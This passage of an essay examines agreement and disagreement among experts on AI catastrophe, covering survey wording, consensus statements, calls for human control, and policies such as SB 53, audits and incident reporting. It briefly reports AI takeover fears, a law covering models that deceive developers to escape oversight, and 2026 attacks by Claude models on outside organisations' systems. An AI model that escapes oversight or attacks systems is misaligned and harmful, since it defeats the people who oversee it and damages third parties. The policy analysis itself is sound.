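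A time limit can exclude a slow disaster. Suppose AI contributes to a long breakdown in food supplies and public order that kills 40 million people a year for 30 years. In total, 1.2 billion people would die, or about 15% of the world's population, but no more than 200 million, or 2.5%, would die in any five-year period. A forecaster who was certain of this future could correctly answer 0% when asked for the chance that 10% of people would die within five years.

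Kasirzadeh's distinction also affects how we read the UCL survey, in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Some who named misinformation or concentrated power may think such harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. We can't tell from the survey how many do, because researchers weren't asked what they thought those harms might lead to.

### Agreement that is nearly true by definition

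The joint statement's signatories agree in their second point that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. They call AI normal partly because people who lose a task to it can usually move to another. Without the terms "strong AGI" and "normal", the claim is roughly that if AI could do almost every task as well as people and more cheaply, people who lost one task to it would struggle to find another. That is close to true by definition, so we can't infer much from it about whether the two teams expect similar futures.

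The claim isn't quite empty, because an economist might reply that laws, or customers who prefer dealing with people, would keep most workers employed even then. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this argument. They accept that their view would fail, or stop being useful, if strong AGI arrived within the decade.

The two teams might still disagree about whether a particular system is strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the term describes a system together with its environment, so they would be reluctant to apply it to a model that had succeeded only in laboratory tests. Surveys also define AGI differently, so "AGI by 2030" is a different forecast under each definition. A system that did all office work at three times the cost of people could count as AGI under LEAP's definition, but not as strong AGI for the signatories, who expect strong AGI to be cheaper than people and to do nearly everything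 people can.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or cause for extinction.

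Hinton worried mainly that AI would become more intelligent than people and take control. Two months later Dario Amodei, another signatory, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Solving alignment would do much less to prevent this kind of misuse than to prevent the takeover Hinton feared.

The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed the statement. A few days later he wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the danger was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, which made it worth taking seriously but no reason to panic, and he had understood the statement to mean that. If the two men had to state their views without the phrase "risk of extinction", Hinton would say that AI might kill everyone and Schneier would disagree. Both would still accept that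 governments should treat AI as a danger on the scale of a pandemic. It is significant that so many prominent people agree on this, but it is less than newspapers reported when they wrote that experts feared extinction.

### Keeping humans in control

In November 2026, several leaders with otherwise different views called for people to keep control of AI. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, after President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese account of their talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". Burnham urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

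None of them defined control, but some gave hints. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation". Only the first wording would cover a decision to shoot down a single drone. Giving a person ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI would also count as involving a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

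Bessent also called the technology "super intelligence". The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers normally reserve the term for AI far more capable than people, so they could mistake a rule about the AI that armies already have for a plan for future machines.

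Burnham's idea of control seems broader. He proposes guardrails including that AI should do what we want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Dario Amodei emphasises political authority instead. He denied wanting people to surrender their free will and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (reported in Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

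These conditions can conflict. A dictator with an obedient AI army could have an officer approve every attack. A person would then be involved in each major operation, as Bessent requires, and the dictator could say that the AI does what "we" want and that the officer can step in, but there would be no democratic process. In another case, an AI might run a country's power grid under a law passed by parliament, while engineers watch for faults and can switch it off. That arrangement could satisfy both Burnham and Amodei, but anyone who thinks control means approving each decision would object, because no person approves the AI's individual decisions.

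Agreeing that people should keep control doesn't settle what governments should do either. At the same talks in Shenzhen, Xi called for human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### How a survey question changed its meaning

People who write surveys can also misinterpret their own questions, as happened with the LEAP survey. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but it had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" from three scenarios in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the mistake, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explains why it matters.

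Take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose this expert also thinks that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress has been rapid, and with 20% probability if it has not. The chance that the panel's most common answer is "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

The institute did not ask for that probability either, although a footnote in its report described the question that way. It asked for a share of the panel. If the expert expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 25% to choose it otherwise, the average share is

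0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 25% ≈ 38%

So the expert could reasonably answer 23%, 36% or 38%, depending on how they read the question. An expert who expected panelists to choose among the three scenarios at random would answer 33%, whatever the expert's own beliefs about AI.

At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". It defended the format by saying that researchers can't score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless somebody later decides whether it happened, and it noted that the report's main findings also had other support. titotal thinks these are fair points, but would also ask experts directly how likely they think rapid progress is. That seems the better design. Even with the correction, nobody can tell which question each respondent was answering.

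Bouchard also objected to the label "slow". The slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Experts who expected less had no slower option, so "slow" covered everything from substantial progress to almost none.

### When a word creates a disagreement

Unclear words can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. If Maya tells a journalist that her p(doom) is 1%, and a colleague with the same beliefs says 10.5%, the journalist will probably report a tenfold disagreement.

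"AGI" causes similar trouble. Suppose Ana says that AGI has arrived because AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Ben says that it hasn't, because AI still can't do a good employee's everyday work. Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. AGI₁ could mean AI that outperforms experts at some difficult intellectual work, and AGI₂ could mean AI that can do nearly any office job. If Ana and Ben both accept that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ does not, they have no further dispute about what AI can do.

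Ana and Ben might still have a reason to argue about the definition if something depended on it, such as the terms of a contract. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights were to end once an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, so a disagreement over the definition could be worth a great deal of money.

The main dispute over catastrophe, however, goes beyond wording. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 collaboration forecast the same carefully defined event, but their estimates were still far apart at the end.

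### Writing a clearer statement

A good consensus statement about AI risk should specify how bad an outcome it covers, whether AI systems or the people using them would cause it, by what date it could happen, and how likely the signatories think it is. It should also say whether it means current systems or much more capable ones. The signatories should also state where they know they disagree, as the two teams did in 2025.

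A specific statement can still attract many signatures. One example might be "There is at least a 1% chance that, before 2100, AI or people using it will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years." In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance and the median superforecaster about 2%, so both could have signed. The superforecaster could not have signed if the statement had said 5%.

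Organisers may prefer a vaguer sentence for political reasons. They could still ask each signatory to give a cause, a date and a probability, and publish the answers next to the names. Schneier's answer would then have appeared beside his signature instead of on his blog a few days later.

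## Which policies do experts who disagree about catastrophe both support?

Experts on both sides of the dispute over catastrophe support more safety research, openness about how companies keep their models safe, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They disagree about whether to slow AI development, require companies to get approval before a release, make them pay for harm, or restrict models that anyone can download.

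### More safety research

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 AI researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with its priority at the time. They defined AI safety research as research meant mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than to make AI more capable. Seventy percent wanted it prioritised more, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

Some of this support must come from people who are not very worried about extinction. In the same survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if all of them were among the 70% who wanted more safety research, the remaining 12 percentage points came from the 42% who gave a lower figure. That means at least 29% of the less worried group agreed, and the true share is probably much higher. But the question didn't include money or what society should give up, so the answers are weak evidence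 of how much these researchers would spend.

### Transparency, audits and whistleblowers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Dean Ball opposed the bill and Daniel Kokotajlo supported it. A few weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Ball and Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

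Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to announce when they first observe a major new capability, and to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Companies would also publish a "safety case", their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. The pair limited the burden on companies, which would not have to reveal how they had achieved a capability or get a regulator to approve a safety case, and could redact its sensitive parts.

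The joint statement that Asterisk published a year later goes further. Its signatories want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training as well as at the end, and legal "safe harbors" for outside researchers who test the systems. They also want governments to have enough expertise to evaluate models themselves, especially where national security is at stake. Kokotajlo helped write both documents, and each has only a few authors, so they show that some opponents agree on these measures but not how many.

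In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85% agreed with each statement. Several measures had 98% agreement, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models.

About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell and several safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but not LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor. The survey is therefore good evidence of agreement among specialists in AGI safety and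 governance, but only weak evidence that sceptics share their views.

The statements were also general, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised the level of agreement. A respondent could support audits without deciding who should pay the auditors or what should happen when a model fails one. The survey didn't include a statement about whistleblowers, though a respondent suggested adding one.

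### How much has become law

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice before signing a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047, but the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

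California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to issue a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an outside audit, but large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

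The EU's AI Act includes similar policies. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Outside evaluation appears mainly in a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act.

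Audits may soon become common in the United States anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Some companies support transparency rules too. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that such rules would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is needed. But any warning they provide is only useful if somebody has time to act on it. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, shares the worry that companies would not have time to prepare safeguards. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive expected AGI to arrive in 2026, but the company had no plan for reaching the level of security that AGI would require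 by then.

### How fast AI should develop

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. In response, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. Few wanted a drastic change, with 5% choosing "much slower" and 16% "much faster".

Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress are only loosely related to their views on catastrophe. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that group, about 40% of the group would still have preferred the current speed or a faster one.

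Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally. This removed a common objection to slowing down, that less careful developers would take the lead. Support for a real policy, which some developers might evade, would probably be lower. But the "current speed" was that of October 2023. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so some researchers who were content with the speed in 2023 may now want slower progress.

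### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in AI development. In October 2025 it released a much stronger demand, given in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

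Almost 65,000 people had signed the petition by the time of a later Future of Life Institute newsletter. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all warned about extinction before, so their signatures don't show support from researchers on the other side of the split. We also can't tell from a petition what share of researchers agree with it, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign.

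Ball called the statement "counterproductive and silly", according to the Marketing AI Institute. One difficulty is meeting the condition for lifting the ban. Researchers who can't agree now on whether AI might kill everyone are unlikely to agree soon that superintelligence is safe, particularly if nobody is allowed to build anything close to it. The ban could therefore last indefinitely, even if most researchers came to think it unnecessary.

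In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, however, Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". That is a reasonable demand of a technology that could cause extinction, but it leaves open who would decide whether the measures were adequate. Someone who supports the statement could also want rapid progress in the meantime, since it is possible to oppose building superintelligence and still want better medical AI as soon as possible.

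### Approval, liability and open models

Ball and Kokotajlo explicitly left out regulatory approval, and the joint statement in Asterisk doesn't mention approval before release, legal liability or limits on open models. These are central questions in Congress, where Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI, but the bills don't show what experts support.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
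|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards | Government must approve each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | Regulator could set them | None | None |
| Republican sponsor | One | None | None |

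All three would let the government block dangerous models. But the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were divided even on a duty to notify a government before a release. On a scale from −2 to 2, academics rated it 1.5 on average and company staff rated it 0.5. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but people who only weakly support notifying a government would presumably support needing its permission even less.

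The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule would probably have covered the summer's attacks by Claude models on outside organisations, if they had caused damage. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

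In principle, a company that expects its models to harm nobody should also expect liability to cost it little. But liability could discourage transparency. Participants at a workshop held by Schuett and colleagues worried that if companies identified and disclosed risks, this could become evidence against them in court. Liability also does little to deter companies from risking human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

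Schuett and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the statement that companies should not release powerful models openly, with weights anyone can download, unless they can show that it is safe enough. The average rating was 1.3, but 13.7% of respondents disagreed, one of the highest shares in the survey. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions, partly because those could leave a few companies in control of AI.

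Politicians also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws such as SB 53. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, quotes a supporter of the July version who wanted uniform rules instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". A September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws while letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

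### Whether cost explains the pattern

Experts mostly agree on measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce information, and they agree less as the cost rises. The earlier formula for the value of a precaution would predict this. In that example, a $10 billion research programme was worth its cost to anyone who put the risk of extinction above 1 in 8,000. A measure that reduced the risk just as much but cost $1 trillion would be worthwhile only above 1.25%. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5%, which would justify either measure, while the median superforecaster in 2022 put it at 0.38%, which would justify only the research programme.

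Schuett and colleagues' ratings don't fit this pattern well. They didn't ask about costs, so the last column is a rough guess:

| What AI companies should do | Average rating | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits before releasing powerful models | 1.8 | Moderate |
| Have a significant fraction of staff work on safety instead of capabilities | 1.7 | High |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Very high |
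| Eventually match the information security of intelligence agencies | 1.4 | High |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 | Low |
| Notify other AI companies before releasing powerful models | 0.4 | Low |

The high rating for pausing may be due to the words "sufficiently dangerous". Two people can agree to pause at that level of danger but disagree about what it is, and one of them may expect AI never to reach it. Company staff, who would bear the burden of a pause, rated pausing 1.4 and the others rated it 1.9, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

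Notifying other companies takes little effort and produces information, but it received the lowest rating of all 50 statements. Only 13% of respondents disagreed with it, while 29% were neutral and 16% said they didn't know, so doubt seems to have been more common than opposition. Some may have thought it impractical, or worried that cooperation between competitors would break antitrust law. Respondents didn't have these reservations about reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other companies, which they rated 1.7.

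Whether a policy can be reversed doesn't reliably predict whether experts support it either. Restricting open models remains one of the more contested measures, even though a government can lift the restriction later and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious person might restrict first for that reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The requirement is drastic, but a company that runs a model on its own computers could keep that ability at fairly low cost, and only using it would be expensive. A developer of open models may be unable to shut down downloaded copies, so its costs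 would depend on how the law treated them.

Approval before release is a better exception, at least in politics. The Trump administration's framework for reviewing models before release is officially voluntary. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the government agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this made government approval an established practice. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the process was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). One of them, Adam Schiff, has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would legally require approval.

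## Can policy rest on agreement without shared reasons?

Laws often rest on agreement among people with different reasons, and AI policy can too. Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction and someone who dismisses the idea can both support a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents. But their reasons matter when somebody has to decide what counts as serious, who should read the reports, and how to punish a company that hides an incident.

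### Agreeing on a decision

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized". As Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, judges who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on the result of a case and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. They look for something more specific that they all accept, and they offer no more theory than the case requires.

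Sunstein gives the example of laws that protect labour unions from coercion by employers. Some people support these laws because they think unions are democratic, others because unions keep the peace in industry or protect workers' basic rights. They don't have to decide whose reason is best to rule against an employer who sacks workers for joining a union. People can also agree on a moderately general principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, while holding different theories of equality.

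Sunstein gives several reasons why this helps a divided society. Judges have many cases and little time, and would never finish if they had to settle moral philosophy first. A court that relied on a grand theory would reject the losing side's deepest convictions as well as their case. The law can change as opinions do, because no court has committed itself to a complete theory. Sunstein also thinks that leaving people's fundamental beliefs alone is a way of respecting those people.

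People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about how to apply it. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers this kind of agreement crucial for writing constitutions, since drafters can agree on "freedom of speech" and leave later generations to argue about what it covers. Living under a constitution then requires agreement on particular practices. The November 2026 calls for humans to keep control of AI were agreements on an abstraction, and governments still have to work out the practices.

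### Agreeing on principles

The philosopher John Rawls wanted a deeper kind of agreement. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he asked how a democracy could stay stable for generations when its citizens will always disagree about religion and morality. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. In his main example, religious believers support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, while followers of Kant or Mill support them because they value autonomy or individuality. Other citizens have no complete moral theory but think the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

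Rawls contrasted this with a truce, or *modus vivendi*. Two hostile states may keep a treaty because breaking it would harm them more than it helped, but either will abandon it if that changes. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress false religion, so they could accept toleration only until one side was strong enough to end it. Rawls distinguished the two kinds of agreement by asking whether each side would keep the arrangement if it became dominant.

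The same test applies to a law on AI incidents. A pessimist who gained full control of AI policy would probably keep the law and add stronger ones. A sceptic who accepted it only to avoid something worse would repeal it, but one who believes the public has a right to know about dangerous products would keep it. Whether the law is a truce therefore depends on why the sceptic supports it.

The agreements Sunstein describes are shallower than Rawls's consensus and easier to reach. They settle a decision, and people may withdraw their support once it no longer suits them. Rawls's consensus should survive a shift in power, but he intended it for a society's basic institutions, not for rules about particular technologies. Sunstein's idea therefore fits most AI policy better, though Rawls's test of whether an agreement would survive a shift in power helps predict which agreements will last.

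Rawls also thought that a truce could deepen, because most people hold their wider beliefs rather loosely. They may come to value an arrangement first and adjust those beliefs later if the two conflict. But he called an agreement on principles "worthless" if it left out how to judge evidence, and he suggested relying on common sense and uncontroversial science. This is hard to do for AI catastrophe, because researchers disagree about what a model's behaviour in a test shows about the danger.

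### Near-term and long-term worries

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a split in AI between researchers who worked on existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worried about much more advanced AI. They argued that policymakers listen more to a united community than to rival factions, and that public quarrels could lead officials to treat both sides as mere interest groups.

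Stix and Maas offered three historical cases. In 2003 the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley had a public dispute that reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to involve politicians in its responsible development. In 1975, by contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists opposed to missile defences remained in close agreement on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

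These cases are better evidence that unity helps than that people can unite without shared reasons. The biologists at Asilomar shared a worry about new infectious organisms, and the opponents of missile defence shared a theory of nuclear deterrence. Stix and Maas briefly mention a closer precedent, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters had very different beliefs about where rights come from.

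Stix and Maas give two conditions for setting a theoretical disagreement aside. The disagreement must be relatively intractable, and there must be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to address. The dispute over AI catastrophe seems to meet the first condition, since eight weeks of paid argument in 2023 barely changed either side's views. The second is harder to meet, because people who expect slow progress may not consider any problem urgent. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others could disagree with their assumption that both conditions hold for AI.

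They argued for acting soon because the young field of AI policy would become more rigid as public perceptions and commercial interests settled, and because political moods could shift. Part of this came true in 2025, when the G7 countries issued a statement on AI that did not include the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, took the omission as a sign of a broader shift. Yet California passed SB 53 the same year, so the opportunity had not disappeared everywhere.

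Stix and Maas suggested cooperating on several issues, including military AI, disinformation and research that people could misuse. With such research, one group may worry about criminals exploiting vulnerable people and the other about the open development of advanced AI, but both can ask researchers to consider misuse before they publish.

Stix and Maas also admit that such agreements have limits. It may be unclear in advance where an agreement will break down. People who settle quickly on policy X might have preferred policy Y if they had kept talking. And a careless agreement may produce only a vague principle, such as that developers should be "responsible", which Stix and Maas call the worst of both worlds because it ends the debate without leading to any action.

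The split they described is also easier to bridge than the one over catastrophe. Both groups wanted policies to limit AI's harms. Today's sceptics include people who think new restrictions would do more harm than AI, so an appeal to shared goals will not persuade them.

### Later attempts

The 2024 proposal by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo fits Sunstein's description well, since both wanted transparency though they had taken opposite sides on California's SB 1047. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball observed that some people in AI policy expect machines to take over all human cognitive labour soon, while others assume this is impossible. A shared proposal lets both groups work together without first agreeing on what they are regulating.

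*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) looks for measures that would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. It recommends that governments avoid overregulation for now while improving their ability to act later, and it suggests reporting duties as one way to do this. A sceptic could accept many of these recommendations but not the paper's main argument, which is that if transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, almost anything that makes the transition even slightly safer is worth doing. Many sceptics reject the premise that it may arrive that soon.

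Governments can also arrive at similar policies without shared reasons. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes the two countries moving towards similar computing thresholds for the most powerful systems and towards testing before deployment. It reports a proposal to limit any international threshold to four extreme risks, so that it can't be used to justify sweeping regulation. A deal between such rivals would probably be a truce by Rawls's test.

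Some researchers would rather preserve disagreement than work around it. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement can improve what people know, and warns against making everyone involved in AI design and governance think alike. This objection applies more strongly to premature consensus than to Sunstein's method, which leaves people free to keep arguing about their reasons. In practice, though, allies may start avoiding awkward questions to keep a coalition together.

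### A duty to report serious incidents

Suppose three people support a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents. Priya works on consumer protection, Tom works on national security, and Lena fears that people will lose control of AI. All three would want the government to know within days if an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died. They would probably write the rest of the law differently:

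| | Priya (consumers) | Tom (security) | Lena (loss of control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies should report | Harm to users, including small losses that affect many people | Cyberattacks, stolen models and help with weapons | AI acting outside its limits, even if it harms nobody |
| Who should receive reports | A product regulator, which then informs the public | A security agency, in confidence | Technical investigators who can warn other developers |
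| Penalties | Fines and compensation for the harm itself | Fines for late reports or leaks | None for honest reports, but heavy ones for concealment |

Each of them could point to an existing American system that Chayes and colleagues describe. The road safety agency runs a portal for defect reports, which would suit Priya. Tom would prefer something like the cyber incident reports that go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Lena might copy aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator.

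The threshold matters most to Priya and Lena. If a faulty AI service costs each of 10,000 customers $500, the total loss is $5 million, far too little for a law about catastrophes to cover. Lena's worst near miss might cost nothing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a similar dispute. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, while some experts want companies to report every incident and near miss. More reports mean more work for companies and officials, but they could reveal harms that look minor individually but are severe in total. One compromise is to add up incidents with the same cause, which EU rules already require for computer failures at financial firms.

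California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape oversight. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers usually have 15 days to report, but if the threat is imminent, they have 24 hours and must report to law enforcement instead of the state's emergency office.

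The attacks by Claude models in the summer of 2026 show how much this leaves out. Lena would certainly have wanted a report, and so would Tom, since the models had broken into real organisations' systems. Priya might have been less interested because no customer was using the product. But the attacks apparently injured nobody, and Anthropic found no sign in its own four cases that the models had tried to evade oversight. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, though Anthropic disclosed the attacks anyway.

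Who should receive incident reports is just as contentious. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain them under SB 53. The reports go to state legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the emergency office will publish a yearly report from 2027. This arrangement suits Tom better than Priya, who wants customers to know which products to avoid. It may not satisfy Lena either, because another company could repeat a dangerous mistake before the yearly report comes out.

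Penalties create the sharpest conflict, because a company that expects punishment for an incident has a reason to hide it. Let C be what it costs the company if an incident becomes known, F the fine for hiding it, and q the chance that somebody finds out. Reporting costs C, while hiding costs q × (C + F) on average. A company that cares only about money will therefore report if

C < q × F / (1 − q)

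With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery, the company will report only incidents that would cost it less than about $111,000. Better protection for whistleblowers might raise the chance of discovery to 50%, which would raise that limit to $1 million.

Priya's fines for harm would raise C, so they would deter careless products but also discourage reports. Confidentiality lowers C, so Tom and Lena would learn more, but Priya's customers would not find out about the incidents. Priya could instead propose a larger fine for concealment, but if an incident would cost the company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, that fine would have to exceed $90 million to make reporting worthwhile.

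Other countries have made different choices about incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions for reporting serious incidents and found that their deadlines were not comparable. Two Brazilian provisions let officials order corrections. India's guidelines keep its national incident database separate from penalties so companies have less to fear from reporting. Lena would probably choose India's approach, and Priya would probably choose Brazil's.

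A single law could combine several of these designs. Companies could send confidential details of near misses to investigators, urgent security reports to Tom's agency, and a public notice to customers about actual harm. That would accommodate all three people fairly well, but it would add paperwork, and someone would still have to decide which reports the agencies may share.

### When circumstances change

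Agreements without shared reasons can collapse when one side's interests change. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, 30 years after signing it, even though many people regarded it as a success of scientific cooperation. The EU requirement to report serious incidents with high-risk AI has also been delayed, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Separate rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk.

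On the other hand, several independent reasons can make a law harder to repeal. Suppose three groups support a law for different reasons, and each has an independent 30% chance of withdrawing its support within ten years. A law that depends on one group has a 70% chance of keeping its support. If any two of the three groups are enough, the chance rises to 78%, but if the law needs all three, it falls to 34%. A broad coalition therefore makes a law more durable only if the law can survive one group's withdrawal.

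Some changes could also strengthen the agreement. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than Lena fears, Priya will still want to know about faulty products. If it turns out more dangerous, Lena will want much stricter rules, but she is unlikely to want fewer reports. And once an agency has prevented a few accidents, people who accepted the law reluctantly may come to value it for its own sake, as Rawls thought citizens could come to value toleration.

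### When conflicts return during enforcement

A vague law can postpone an argument until somebody has to apply it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gives four aims for the EU's reporting duty: to detect risks early, ensure accountability, act quickly and build public trust. Hardly anyone would object to these aims, but they can conflict. To get early warnings, some officials may promise leniency to companies that report incidents, while others may fine those companies for what they reported in order to hold them accountable.

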